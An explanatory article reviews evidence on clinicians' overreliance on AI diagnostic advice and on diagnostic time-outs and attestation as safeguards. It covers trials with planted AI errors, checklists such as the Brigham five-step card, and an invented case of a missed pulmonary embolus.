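# Diagnostic time-outs and attestation requirements as safeguards against overreliance on AI in clinical care

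## What is overreliance on AI, and what are these safeguards?

Overreliance on AI in clinical care means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. The advice may come from a clinical decision support system, which is software that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about a patient, or from a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. The US federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer, in which the AI system produces the first answer and the clinician accepts, rejects or revises it. Two proposed safeguards are meant to ensure that this review happens. A diagnostic time-out is a structured pause in which clinicians use set questions to re-examine a working diagnosis before acting on it. An attestation is a recorded statement by a named clinician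 that a specified review took place.

*A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* describes a real case in which a radiologist's review failed to catch an AI error. An elderly patient sought care after a fall for a painful left shoulder with reduced movement. An AI algorithm read the emergency radiographs as showing an undisplaced fracture at the top of the arm bone, a break whose pieces have stayed in line. The radiologist examined the images and confirmed this reading. An emergency physician with little experience of radiographs trusted the report, and the orthopaedic surgeon, who heard only that there was an undisplaced fracture, recommended follow-up after two weeks. New radiographs then showed a dislocated shoulder, which was also visible on the first images. The patient developed a full tear of the rotator cuff, the tendons that hold the joint, and lost much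 of the shoulder's movement.

A time-out could have been held before the radiologist signed the report, or before the surgeon decided on a two-week wait, and would have required someone to ask what else might explain the stiff shoulder. An attestation would have required the radiologist, when signing, to state that they had read the radiographs and formed their own view. The second and third doctors relied on the radiologist's reading but could not tell how independent it was of the algorithm's, and an attestation would have given them that information. It is unclear whether either safeguard would have saved the joint. The account does not establish that the radiologist relied on the AI, and radiologists also miss dislocations when they work without AI.

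### Diagnostic error and the biases behind it

A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that is wrong, late or missing. Such errors were common before AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites American estimates that the error rate in outpatient care is 5.08%, or about 12 million adults a year, and that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year. So a fair assessment of clinicians using fallible AI compares them with clinicians working without it, who also make mistakes.

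Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own reasoning. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM* (clinical reasoning and decision-making) names time pressure as one possible cause. AHRQ defines a related problem, automation complacency, as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. Roughly, automation bias leads a clinician to accept the AI's wrong answer, while complacency leads a clinician to stop looking for what the AI has left out. The shoulder case looks more like complacency, if the AI played a part at all, because the algorithm's failure was an omission.

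Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of the same kind of failure, in which ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately overrepresented AI errors in the set, so we can infer little about ordinary screening from the size of the drop.

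Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer, whether it comes from oneself or the AI. In a hypothetical case from *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, a junior emergency doctor types a patient's atypical chest pain into a chatbot, which lists a broad range of possibilities but ranks muscle pain and anxiety highest. The doctor then delays the troponin test, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle, and diagnoses a heart attack late. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point to a simulation in which an LLM also anchored, much as clinicians do, plausibly because of the content and order of the information in the prompt. A doctor who enters mainly the findings that fit a hunch may therefore get the same hunch back as an apparent second opinion.

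### Two rates of misplaced reliance

Biases are hard to observe directly. What researchers can count is how often clinicians accept or reject advice of known quality, and that gives two conditional probabilities:

- Overreliance = P(accept | AI wrong), the share of wrong advice that clinicians accept.
- Underreliance = P(reject | AI right), the share of right advice that clinicians reject.

Either rate is easy to bring to zero alone. A clinician who rejects everything never over-relies, and one who accepts everything never under-relies. A safeguard has to answer for both, and how they trade off depends on how often the AI errs. If *e* is the AI's error rate, clinicians mishandle its advice in this share of all cases:

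*e* × P(accept | AI wrong) + (1 − *e*) × P(reject | AI right)

In a hypothetical example, an AI errs in 10% of cases, and clinicians accept 40% of its wrong advice (overreliance) and reject 5% of its right advice (underreliance). They mishandle 4% + 4.5% = 8.5% of cases. Suppose a compulsory pause halves overreliance to 20% but makes clinicians more suspicious of the AI, so that underreliance doubles to 10%. The total rises to 2% + 9% = 11%. If the AI errs in 30% of cases, the same pause lowers the total from 15.5% to 13%. With these numbers, the pause helps only when the AI errs in more than 20% of cases. A study that reports only a fall in overreliance therefore doesn't show whether patients would benefit.

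Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured a narrower version of both rates. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its cited sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician was initially wrong and the AI was right, the physician took the advice 64.3% of the time. When the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up about 35% of the time.

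That last figure varied widely with how physicians judged the citations. Physicians who saw no support in the sources for the AI's wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the cause remains open. Their design also cannot separate the AI's effect from the effect of thinking again. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that displaying sources will by itself produce careful review.

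Underreliance, in which clinicians ignore correct AI suggestions, attracts less attention, perhaps because such cases are rarely written up. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that one possible reason is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports a stronger claim from an essay in the journal JAMA that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. If that holds for a given task, every extra human check on the AI reduces accuracy.

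### The Lahore trial of planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore ran a randomised trial that tested whether physicians who understand how LLMs fail can protect themselves against overreliance. The results were published in NEJM AI in 2026. According to their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the participants were 44 physicians registered in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are written cases used in place of real patients.

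Half the physicians could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Consulting them was optional, and everyone could also use conventional resources. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

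The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). A secondary outcome scored only the diagnosis each physician ranked first. According to MedPath, a trial-registry site, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one none. The adjusted difference on this outcome was 18.3 percentage points (10.0 to 26.6). Amoei and colleagues, who cite the journal version, also report a loss of 14 to 18 percentage points.

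These figures are differences in score, so they do not give the probability that a physician accepts the AI's answer when it is wrong, P(accept | AI wrong). They may understate the effect of a wrong answer on a physician who reads it, because about three in ten participants did not consult the AI and, if the averages cover all six cases, as the design suggests, half of those cases had no planted error. However, the AI was badly wrong in the other half, which makes it far less reliable than any system a hospital should use, so the trial cannot be used to estimate how much harm overreliance does in ordinary care.

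Sánchez also points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It shows that these physicians could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped somewhat. The sample was also small and from one country, and the physicians worked on paper cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50, six more than the preprint reports. The same research group tested warning cues as a remedy in a later trial.

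In another experiment, a mammography study that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists received suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, again far more often than a system in clinical use would be. AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient-safety site, summarises a vignette study in which ordinary AI models raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from a baseline of 73%, while systematically biased models lowered it by more than the ordinary ones had raised it.

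In a reply to the Lahore trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the effect of wrong AI advice resembles that of any other wrong information, and that clinicians should defer to the AI, scrutinise it or collaborate with it depending on how well it performs.

The first claim has some support from an experiment that Sánchez cites. Researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount. The Lahore trial did not test this claim, because its comparison group received correct AI advice and no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. If the claim is right, "automation bias" is partly a misleading name, and safeguards against bad advice in general are also relevant to AI. The problem would be no smaller, because an AI tool can advise on every patient in a hospital, which no colleague does.

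The second claim is consistent with the two rates, because a sceptical check helps less when the AI is more reliable. But it is hard to know how reliable an AI is. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later studied it across 38,455 hospitalisations and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the error rate. A hospital that has measured the tool on its own cases is therefore better placed than a doctor at the bedside to choose between deferring to the AI and scrutinising it.

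### How the two safeguards differ

Both safeguards depend on independent review, in which the clinician forms a judgment from the patient's own data that could differ from the AI's. Amoei and colleagues show why with an example in which a hospital examines 1,000 cases and finds that its clinicians err in 9.5% of them and the AI in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). If the hospital instead finds that both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, they fail together about twice as often as expected by chance, and the second check catches fewer errors than the hospital assumed. Hard cases can cause this overlap because both the clinician and the AI are more likely to get them wrong. Deference also causes it, because a clinician who adopts the AI's answer adopts any error in it.

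A diagnostic time-out is meant to change how clinicians think about a case while they can still change their decision. An attestation, which can be a ticked box or a written reason, records who reviewed what. It may also affect clinicians' thinking if knowing they will have to sign makes them review the case more carefully.

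## What happens in a diagnostic time-out?

In a surgical time-out, the team stops before the first incision and confirms aloud that it has the correct patient, operation and side of the body. In a diagnostic time-out, the team also pauses, but the questions are harder. A surgical team can look up which knee needs surgery, but during a diagnostic time-out perhaps nobody knows the answer yet, so the team can go through every question and still be wrong.

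### From operating-room checklists to diagnostic ones

*Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) proposed that doctors use checklists for diagnosis much as pilots do before take-off. Pilots began using them routinely after a Boeing 299 bomber crashed in 1935 because its pilot had not released the elevator locks. More recently, surgical deaths fell by half in an international project after operating rooms introduced a 19-item checklist. Diagnosis seemed to need something similar because doctors recognise most illnesses quickly, by pattern, and analyse slowly only when a case looks odd. Quick recognition usually works, but a doctor who misreads a familiar-looking case often feels as sure as one who reads it correctly, and so has no reason to slow down.

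Ely and colleagues wrote a general checklist for any diagnosis, lists of possible causes for 46 common complaints, and lists of known pitfalls for particular diseases. The time-out is a step in the general checklist, after the history, examination and first tests but before the treatment plan. The doctor asks whether the work-up was comprehensive, whether mental shortcuts or any other bias affected their judgment, whether they need a diagnosis now or can wait, and what the worst case would be. Two techniques help the doctor answer these questions. One is to "consider the opposite" by asking why the illness can't be something else. The other is "prospective hindsight", a technique from military planning in which the doctor imagines a future where the diagnosis has turned out wrong and asks what they missed.

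Ely tried the lists of causes in his own clinic for two years. One patient was a 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease, coronary artery disease and metastatic ovarian cancer, who came in short of breath. Four days earlier, the clinic had treated her for a flare of the lung disease and sent her home. This time her wheezing cleared after two doses of an inhaled drug, which fitted the same diagnosis, but she still felt breathless. Ely went through the list for breathlessness with the resident (a doctor in training), and they ordered a D-dimer, a blood test that rises when the body breaks down a clot. The result was more than 27 times the upper limit of normal, and a scan then showed pulmonary emboli (clots lodged in the arteries of the lungs). Ely and colleagues caution that many other reviews left the diagnosis unchanged and many led to further tests with negative results.

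The questions later became more concrete. In *Preventing Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care*, Ely and Graber (2016) ask doctors whether they accepted the first diagnosis that came to mind, whether the patient arrived with a diagnosis that may be incorrect, and whether they took the history and reviewed the radiographs themselves. They also ask about fatigue and the end of a shift. A doctor can answer most of these from memory. The 2011 question about bias is harder to answer because, as Ely and Graber concede, people are very bad at noticing their own biases while being influenced by them.

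### The five-step card from Brigham and Women's Hospital

Garber, Garabedian and colleagues (2023), in *Developing, pilot testing, and refining requirements for 3 EHR-integrated interventions*, describe how they built a time-out for the general medicine wards of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They took content from existing checklists and matched it to the failures behind past diagnostic errors at the hospital. Then they tested a prototype with 18 clinicians in eight sessions over four weeks and revised it after each session. The main changes were to cut the number of steps and to let clinicians hold the time-out inside or outside the patient's room. The final card has five steps:

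1. "Name the primary working diagnosis." Clinicians also ask whether the patient might understand the diagnosis differently.
2. "Identify what does and doesn't fit with the primary working diagnosis." They look for unexplained symptoms, unexpected responses to treatment and test results that disagree.
3. "Discuss alternative diagnoses." The patient might have an unusual form of a common disease, several diseases at once or a complication of treatment. Clinicians also check that they have ruled out the "don't-miss" diagnoses.
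4. "Identify potential gaps in the diagnostic process and consider changes to the plan." They go back over the history and data with the patient, the family and other clinicians, and consider further tests.
5. "Communicate diagnostic uncertainty." They check that the patient understands and agrees with the possibilities and the plan, and they update the record.

The order is sensible because a team that has just listed what doesn't fit can test each alternative in step 3 against that list, and is less likely to recite possibilities at random.

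The back of the card lists situations in which to consider a time-out. These include a history limited by confusion or a language barrier, a symptom without a clear cause, a chronic disease that worsens with no obvious trigger, and a treatment that does not work as expected. The card also lists transfers, disagreement among consultants, and a patient's doubts about the diagnosis. Below these triggers, it explains five biases with examples. The example for anchoring is a doctor who admits a patient with a presumed urinary infection and then dismisses a negative urine culture. Garber and colleagues also built a dashboard in the electronic record to flag patients at higher risk of diagnostic error and suggest a time-out.

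The card has no rule about who may call a time-out or who must attend, so one clinician can work through it alone. According to AHRQ's *Improving the Safety of Diagnosis and Therapy in the Inpatient Setting*, the time-out is available as a pocket card, an app and a Smart Phrase, a block of template text that clinicians can insert into the record. They should record their uncertainty and current reasoning to help whoever sees the patient next. In the shoulder case, a note that the stiffness remained unexplained might have led the surgeon to look again.

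### A paediatric time-out from a record template

Presenters at a 2024 meeting on paediatric hospital medicine taught a more formal version for children's wards. The Hospitalist's *PHM 2024 Session Recap* reports that the team uses a template in Epic, a commercial electronic record, and takes about five minutes. Reasons to hold a time-out include atypical symptoms, an unclear diagnosis, test results that no longer fit, and any team member's "gut feeling" that something is off. Concerns that come up in regular updates with the charge nurse, who coordinates the nursing shift, can also lead to one. These updates cover trends in vital signs, fluid intake and output, progress since the day before, what could go wrong, and any worries from the bedside nurse or family.

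The senior doctor and the residents attend, along with the bedside nurse, a respiratory therapist or the charge nurse. They fill in four parts, in the same order as an ordinary progress note. The subjective part records the concern that prompted the time-out. In the objective part, the team lists treatments that could be masking symptoms, then reviews the vital signs, laboratory results, missing data, and the radiology images as well as the reports. For the assessment, the team states the leading diagnosis and the evidence for and against it, names the diagnoses it must not miss, and asks whether another organ system could produce the same symptoms. The plan lists the next steps, such as a fresh history and examination, new tests, closer monitoring or a specialist's opinion.

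The presenters gave two real cases. In one, a child had a new fast heart rate, and the team gave extra fluids and monitored the child more closely, without delaying discharge. In the other, a child with a viral chest infection had not improved when expected. The time-out led the team to take a new history and repeat the examination. As a result, they diagnosed botulism, a paralysing illness caused by a bacterial toxin, and treated it promptly. Presenters choose cases that teach well, so these two do not indicate how often teams find something during a time-out.

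They advise against a time-out when a child is deteriorating rapidly, because the team has to act before it can deliberate. The Brigham card lists rapid-response calls and cardiac arrests among its triggers, which is consistent with this advice if the time-out takes place once the patient is stable.

### Practical worries

Clinicians who tested the Brigham card worried about when to start a time-out, and confident clinicians see no need for one. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a review of missed chest disease, argues that awareness alone is not enough because biases operate precisely when the clinician believes the diagnosis is settled. It recommends that an event prompt the time-out, for example when a patient treated for asthma does not improve. The doctor should then ask whether the diagnosis is right before asking which drug to add.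 A senior doctor in the Brigham focus groups said that after several days of caring for a patient, it becomes harder to rethink the diagnosis unless something prompts it. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* suggests also taking a time-out just after an interruption, when a clinician may have lost track of the reasoning.

The testers were also unsure who should start a time-out. A nurse may notice before the doctor does that a patient isn't improving, but may hesitate to question the diagnosis. *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Cincinnati Children's Hospital that let nurses on a 48-bed ward call one. Before the trial, 28% of 90 surveyed nurses reported that at least one of their patients in the previous eight weeks would have benefited from a time-out. Over the next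 six months nurses called 13, or about one every two weeks, so the practice did not become routine. That is fewer than the survey might suggest, although several nurses may have had the same patient in mind. Six of the 13 led to further tests or examinations, and two led the team to escalate care.

The length of a time-out depends on the tool and on whether one counts the time spent gathering people. Ely and Graber put a review of their checklist at less than two minutes, and the Brigham clinicians needed two to three minutes per case. The Brigham cases were simulated, so that figure excludes the time needed to gather busy people on a ward. Focus group participants suggested holding time-outs in the afternoon, when wards are quieter. Some also found parts of the card redundant.

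Sources disagree about whether to hold the time-out in front of the patient. Ely and Graber favour reading the checklist aloud to the patient. They report that patients appreciate the extra thought and often add useful history, and they compare it to a pilot's preflight check, which reassures passengers. The Child Health Patient Safety Organization's *Team Diagnostic Timeout Template* also lists the patient and family as team members. Those who presented the five-minute paediatric version would leave the family out and tell them the outcome afterwards, because talk of frightening diagnoses can distress parents and because staff may speak less freely in front of them. Brigham clinicians also worried about disclosing uncertainty to patients.

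Both sides argue from experience, and none of these sources compares the two arrangements. A team can use both in the same time-out, asking the patient or parents for more history and discussing the alarming possibilities elsewhere. When the gap is in the history, the team should still talk with the patient, since staff cannot fill that gap by discussing the case among themselves.

### Questions to add when AI has given advice

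Suggested diagnoses were a problem before AI. Ely and colleagues warned that a diagnosis gains "enormous inertia" once someone has proposed it and passed it on, so later doctors may fail to consider alternatives. Their remedy is for doctors to take the patient's history themselves, and it applies equally when the suggestion comes from software. But a doctor can ask a colleague what they examined and what they were unsure about, while an AI system may present its answer without indicating what information it lacked. AHRQ also warns that clinicians may scrutinise an AI's output less when it agrees with what they already suspect. They then feel little doubt, so a time-out that depends on doubt will not start. The event triggers on the Brigham card are therefore especially useful when AI and clinician agree.

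Four more questions would adapt a time-out to AI advice: What data did the AI receive? What information could it not access? Which finding would contradict its answer? What would the clinician conclude without that answer?

What the AI could not see depends on the kind of system. An LLM works from what somebody typed into it, whereas a clinical decision support system reads particular fields of the record, which may be hours out of date. Neither can take account of a swollen leg that nobody has entered. Asking what the AI could not see therefore helps the clinician identify which parts of the examination and history they have to supply. If the AI's input included the doctor's own admission note, its agreement with the doctor is not an independent second opinion.

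Asking which finding would contradict the AI's answer commits clinicians to a test that the answer could fail. They should name the finding before they look for it, because an awkward result is easy to explain away afterwards. The hardest question to answer honestly is what they would conclude without the AI, because they have already read its suggestion. This is one reason some researchers want clinicians to record a judgment first.

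The Brigham time-out card and the Child Health Patient Safety Organization's time-out template contain no question about AI, and The Hospitalist reports none in the paediatric version. All three include a question about what conflicts with the working diagnosis, and a team can use the same wording to question an AI's answer.

A teaching method called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation) comes closer. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) proposes it for supervisors whose trainees use AI. According to a summary by the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), which adapts the method to psychology, the supervisor asks trainees to explain their own reasoning before revealing the AI's input, then asks which prompts they used and whether and how the output changed their thinking. These questions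 overlap with two of the four above, since the prompts show what information the LLM had and the trainee's own account comes before the AI's answer. But UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* presents the method as a model for teaching clinical reasoning, and a conversation between supervisor and trainee differs from a ward team's decision about treatment.

Other published questions are for the people who design or install AI systems. UCLA Health describes five questions from researchers, including whether the AI's information should appear immediately or only after the doctor's initial review. A clinician usually cannot change that. Asking what the AI could not see, and using all four questions together in a time-out, are therefore proposals.

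### A worked case: breathlessness in a patient with heart failure

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman with known heart failure comes to hospital short of breath. A decision support system in the record suggests a flare of heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs. The admitting doctor had the same thought and prescribes a diuretic, which makes the kidneys shed fluid. But the patient has a blood clot in her lungs (a pulmonary embolus) and needs an anticoagulant to stop it from growing.

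By the next morning the patient has passed three litres of urine, but she is as breathless as before and needs slightly more oxygen. The nurse points out that two triggers on the Brigham card now apply. The patient has not responded to treatment as expected, and nobody has found a reason for her heart failure to worsen, since she has taken her tablets and her heart rhythm is normal. She is stable enough to allow a short discussion, so the doctor, the nurse and the ward pharmacist go through the card outside her room.

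They begin by naming the working diagnosis, a flare of heart failure, and the doctor adds that the AI suggested it too. They then check what data the AI used. It had the list of past diagnoses, the emergency department's blood results and the triage note, all from before the first dose of diuretic, so it could not have taken the failed treatment into account. The doctor also realises that she and the AI both relied heavily on the same past diagnosis, so their agreement is weaker support than it seemed.

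Next they list which findings fit the AI's answer and which don't. The patient's history fits, and so does her high level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. But her BNP is high at every clinic visit, and an embolus can also raise it. The pharmacist asks which finding would contradict the AI's answer. The doctor replies that a flare should come with signs of extra fluid and ease when the fluid leaves. The doctor opens the chest radiograph herself and finds the lungs clear. The patient's weight on arrival was the same as at her last clinic visit, and passing three litres of urine has brought her no relief.

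They look for alternatives on the breathlessness checklist that Ely and Graber published, which marks pulmonary embolus, pneumonia, heart attack and anaemia as commonly missed. The doctor then asks herself what she would conclude without the AI and without the old diagnosis. She would have thought of a clot first if a woman with a healthy heart had arrived with low oxygen and clear lungs.

In the fourth step, the team asks what information the AI lacked. The nurse mentions that the patient's left calf looked swollen during a wash an hour ago, which she has not yet charted. The doctor goes back into the room, examines the leg and asks again how the breathlessness began. The patient answers that it came on suddenly, two days after a ten-hour coach journey. The triage note contained only "short of breath, known heart failure". The doctor orders a CT scan of the lung arteries without waiting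 for a D-dimer, because her suspicion is already high and many older inpatients have a raised level anyway. She also pauses the diuretic and checks the patient's bleeding risk to decide whether to start an anticoagulant before the scan.

Finally, she tells the patient that she doubts the first diagnosis and why she wants the scan. In the record she replaces "flare of heart failure" with "breathlessness, cause uncertain, pulmonary embolus suspected". She notes what the AI suggested, which information it lacked and why she disagrees. The scan shows the clot, and treatment starts that morning.

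The swollen calf and the coach journey were much of the reason for the scan in this case, and both details came from people whom a doctor working alone with the card might not have asked. Many patients with an embolus have no swollen leg. Had the calf been normal, the team would have had to decide on the scan from the clear lungs and the failed treatment alone. Breathlessness in a patient with heart failure is often caused by a flare, and the same five steps could then lead to a negative scan that exposes the patient to radiation and to contrast dye, which can harm weak kidneys.

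## Do time-outs reduce diagnostic error when no AI is involved?

In experiments with written cases, doctors become slightly more accurate on average when they review a diagnosis in a structured way, but nobody appears to have shown a clear fall in diagnostic errors among real patients. Successes such as the botulism case are weak evidence of such a fall, because without a time-out the team might have reached the same diagnosis a day later, when the child still had not improved. To measure the benefit, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors paused with similar patients whose doctors did not, and judge which diagnoses were wrong, but most field studies have measured something easier to count.

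### Field studies in clinics and hospitals

Huang, Kriegel and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, tested a pause at an academic primary care practice in Boston. Clinicians received an alert when they saw an urgent-care patient who had already been to urgent care in the previous two weeks. This trigger is sensible because a patient who comes back that soon may have been misdiagnosed the first time. Over two phases totaling nine months, clinicians received 135 alerts and responded to 82. They reported doing something new after 13% of the alerts, or about 18. When the researchers audited the charts six months later, the diagnosis had changed in 13% of cases.

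The pilot had no control group of returning patients whose clinicians received no alert, so the two 13% figures can't show that the pauses caught the errors. A changed diagnosis isn't always an error either, as some illnesses become recognisable only with time. In focus groups, the clinicians said the pauses were brief and fairly easy to fit in, but would have preferred a real-time prompt for patients at higher risk.

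Researchers at the University of Michigan studied hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) during admitting shifts in 2018 and 2019. In the second part of the study, the doctors could choose to use a diagnostic checklist and other aids, including privacy screens, noise-cancelling headphones and a breathing exercise. The analysis covered 37 physicians and 160 patients, and the doctors used the checklist in 17 of 44 shifts (39%). Their average confidence in the leading diagnosis was 7.7 out of 10 before the aids were available and 7.8 afterwards. The number of diagnoses they listed on admission went from 1.8 to 2.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The average number of laboratory tests rose from 4.7 to 6.1.

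Nobody checked whether the Michigan diagnoses were right, so the extra tests may have been useful or wasted. Interviews with five of the doctors help explain why the checklist was used so little. One dismissed its contents as "third year medical school stuff", and another said that his usual way of writing up a patient already served as his checklist. The study is therefore better evidence about whether busy, experienced doctors will use an optional checklist than about the effects of using one.

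In *Diagnostic Reboot*, Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021) asked senior residents on hospital teaching teams to use a reassessment tool when a diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. Over six months the residents identified only 32 such patients, 7 while the tool was in use and 25 in the control period. Doctors later ruled out the leading diagnosis in 3 of the 7 and 13 of the 25. These numbers are far too small to show an effect in either direction. The low count may also mean that residents seldom regard a diagnosis as uncertain, in which case they would seldom use a tool reserved for uncertain diagnoses.

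Garber, Lam and colleagues tested the five-step card from Brigham and Women's Hospital more carefully, with diagnostic error as the outcome. Their study, *An EHR-Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care*, compared general medicine patients from July 2019 to March 2020, before the card came into use, with patients from January to September 2021. The hospital introduced the card together with an algorithm that estimated each patient's risk of a diagnostic error and a questionnaire that asked patients about their diagnosis. The researchers selected 675 of 9,147 cases. They took every patient who had moved to intensive care but only 2.4% of those with no warning signs, and weighted the results to represent all the patients. Two hospitalists reviewed each case independently, and a panel of experts reviewed any cases on which they disagreed.

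The estimated error rate was 20.9% before the new tools were introduced and 16.5% after. If the tools accounted for the whole difference, they prevented one error for about every 23 patients. However, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.47. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, so the data are compatible with anything from halving the odds of error to raising them by nearly half. The study was too small to show whether the tools reduced errors. Even a simple before-and-after comparison would need roughly 1,200 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 20.9% to 16.5%, and this one had fewer than 340.

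Harmful errors did fall among high-risk patients, but the researchers found this in comparisons they had not planned in advance. Anyone who examines enough subgroups will probably find a favourable result by chance. All errors in high-risk patients, harmful or not, fell from 21.9% to 15.6%, but this was again compatible with no effect.

Other features of the study could have biased the result in either direction. The roughly 20 reviewers had taken part in the intervention, which may have made them more lenient towards the later cases. The COVID-19 pandemic changed who was in hospital and limited the training to virtual sessions, short videos, a podcast and newsletters, so clinicians may have used the card less than in a normal year. Because the three tools were introduced together, even a clear fall in errors would not have shown that the time-out caused it.

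### Does slowing down help?

In experiments by Jonathan Sherbino, Geoffrey Norman and their colleagues, doctors who diagnosed written cases quickly were right at least as often as slower doctors. This casts doubt on part of the argument for time-outs, that quick judgments are more likely to be wrong. But the faster doctors may simply have been better at diagnosis.

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, removed that explanation by comparing each doctor's correct answers with the same doctor's mistakes. They gave 117 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands and the United States eight written cases each. The residents averaged 115 seconds on the cases they got right and 129 seconds on those they got wrong. Hard cases take longer and also produce more mistakes, which could explain much of the difference, so the result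 does not show that hurrying makes a doctor more accurate.

Researchers have to assign extra time at random to find out what it does. Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, gave ten written cases to 36 fourth-year trainees in maxillofacial surgery in Peshawar, Pakistan, and allowed half of them 15 minutes and the other half 30. The two groups made similar numbers of errors (p = 0.74). But the shorter limit put little pressure on the trainees, who used an average of 52 of the 90 seconds it allowed per case. The other group used an average of 68 seconds, so the experiment tested the effect of only about 16 extra seconds per case, on a small number of people.

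Khan and colleagues also cite a controlled trial by Norman's group in which encouraging doctors to slow down did not improve accuracy, and an experiment in which severe time pressure caused novices to make more errors. These findings are compatible because more time helps a junior doctor who is badly rushed but adds little for a doctor who has already had enough.

A checklist may also fail to slow anyone down. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a checklist based on the acronym SLOW, with questions about whether the doctor was sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. In a randomised online trial, 76 doctors and medical students worked through ten cases designed to trigger particular biases. Those who had to complete the checklist after each case got 2.8 right on average, and those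 without it got 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The checklist group took only about 11 seconds longer per case, which could also be due to chance, and O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some participants just clicked through the prompts.

The trial was weaker than planned because roughly three-quarters of the 300 people recruited dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving far fewer than the 168 or so participants its designers had wanted. In separate interviews, O'Sullivan and Schofield asked 20 doctors and students to think aloud while solving the same cases. Those who used the checklist liked it, and it seemed to make them more thoughtful. Given the trial's scores, users' approval is poor evidence that a time-out works, yet pilots such as the nurse-led one in Cincinnati have relied heavily on such approval.

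The interviews suggested one benefit that a score for correct answers would not measure. Some participants kept a wrong diagnosis but made a safer plan after considering the opposite. For example, a doctor who still believes that a child has a viral infection might tell the parents which symptoms mean they should bring the child back.

### Guided reflection

The most promising results come from deliberate reflection, a procedure developed by Silvia Mamede of Erasmus University Rotterdam and her colleagues. According to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, the doctor reads a case and gives an initial diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings that would be expected but are missing. The doctor then proposes alternative diagnoses and makes the same lists for each. These steps are close to the second and third steps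 of the Brigham card, so the experiments on reflection are the nearest thing to a laboratory test of a time-out.

In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) asked 42 residents in Brazil to diagnose 16 cases, some by recognising a pattern and others by reflecting. Reflection improved accuracy in complex cases but made no difference in simple ones. One would expect this if doctors already get most simple cases right, and it is an argument against holding a time-out for every patient.

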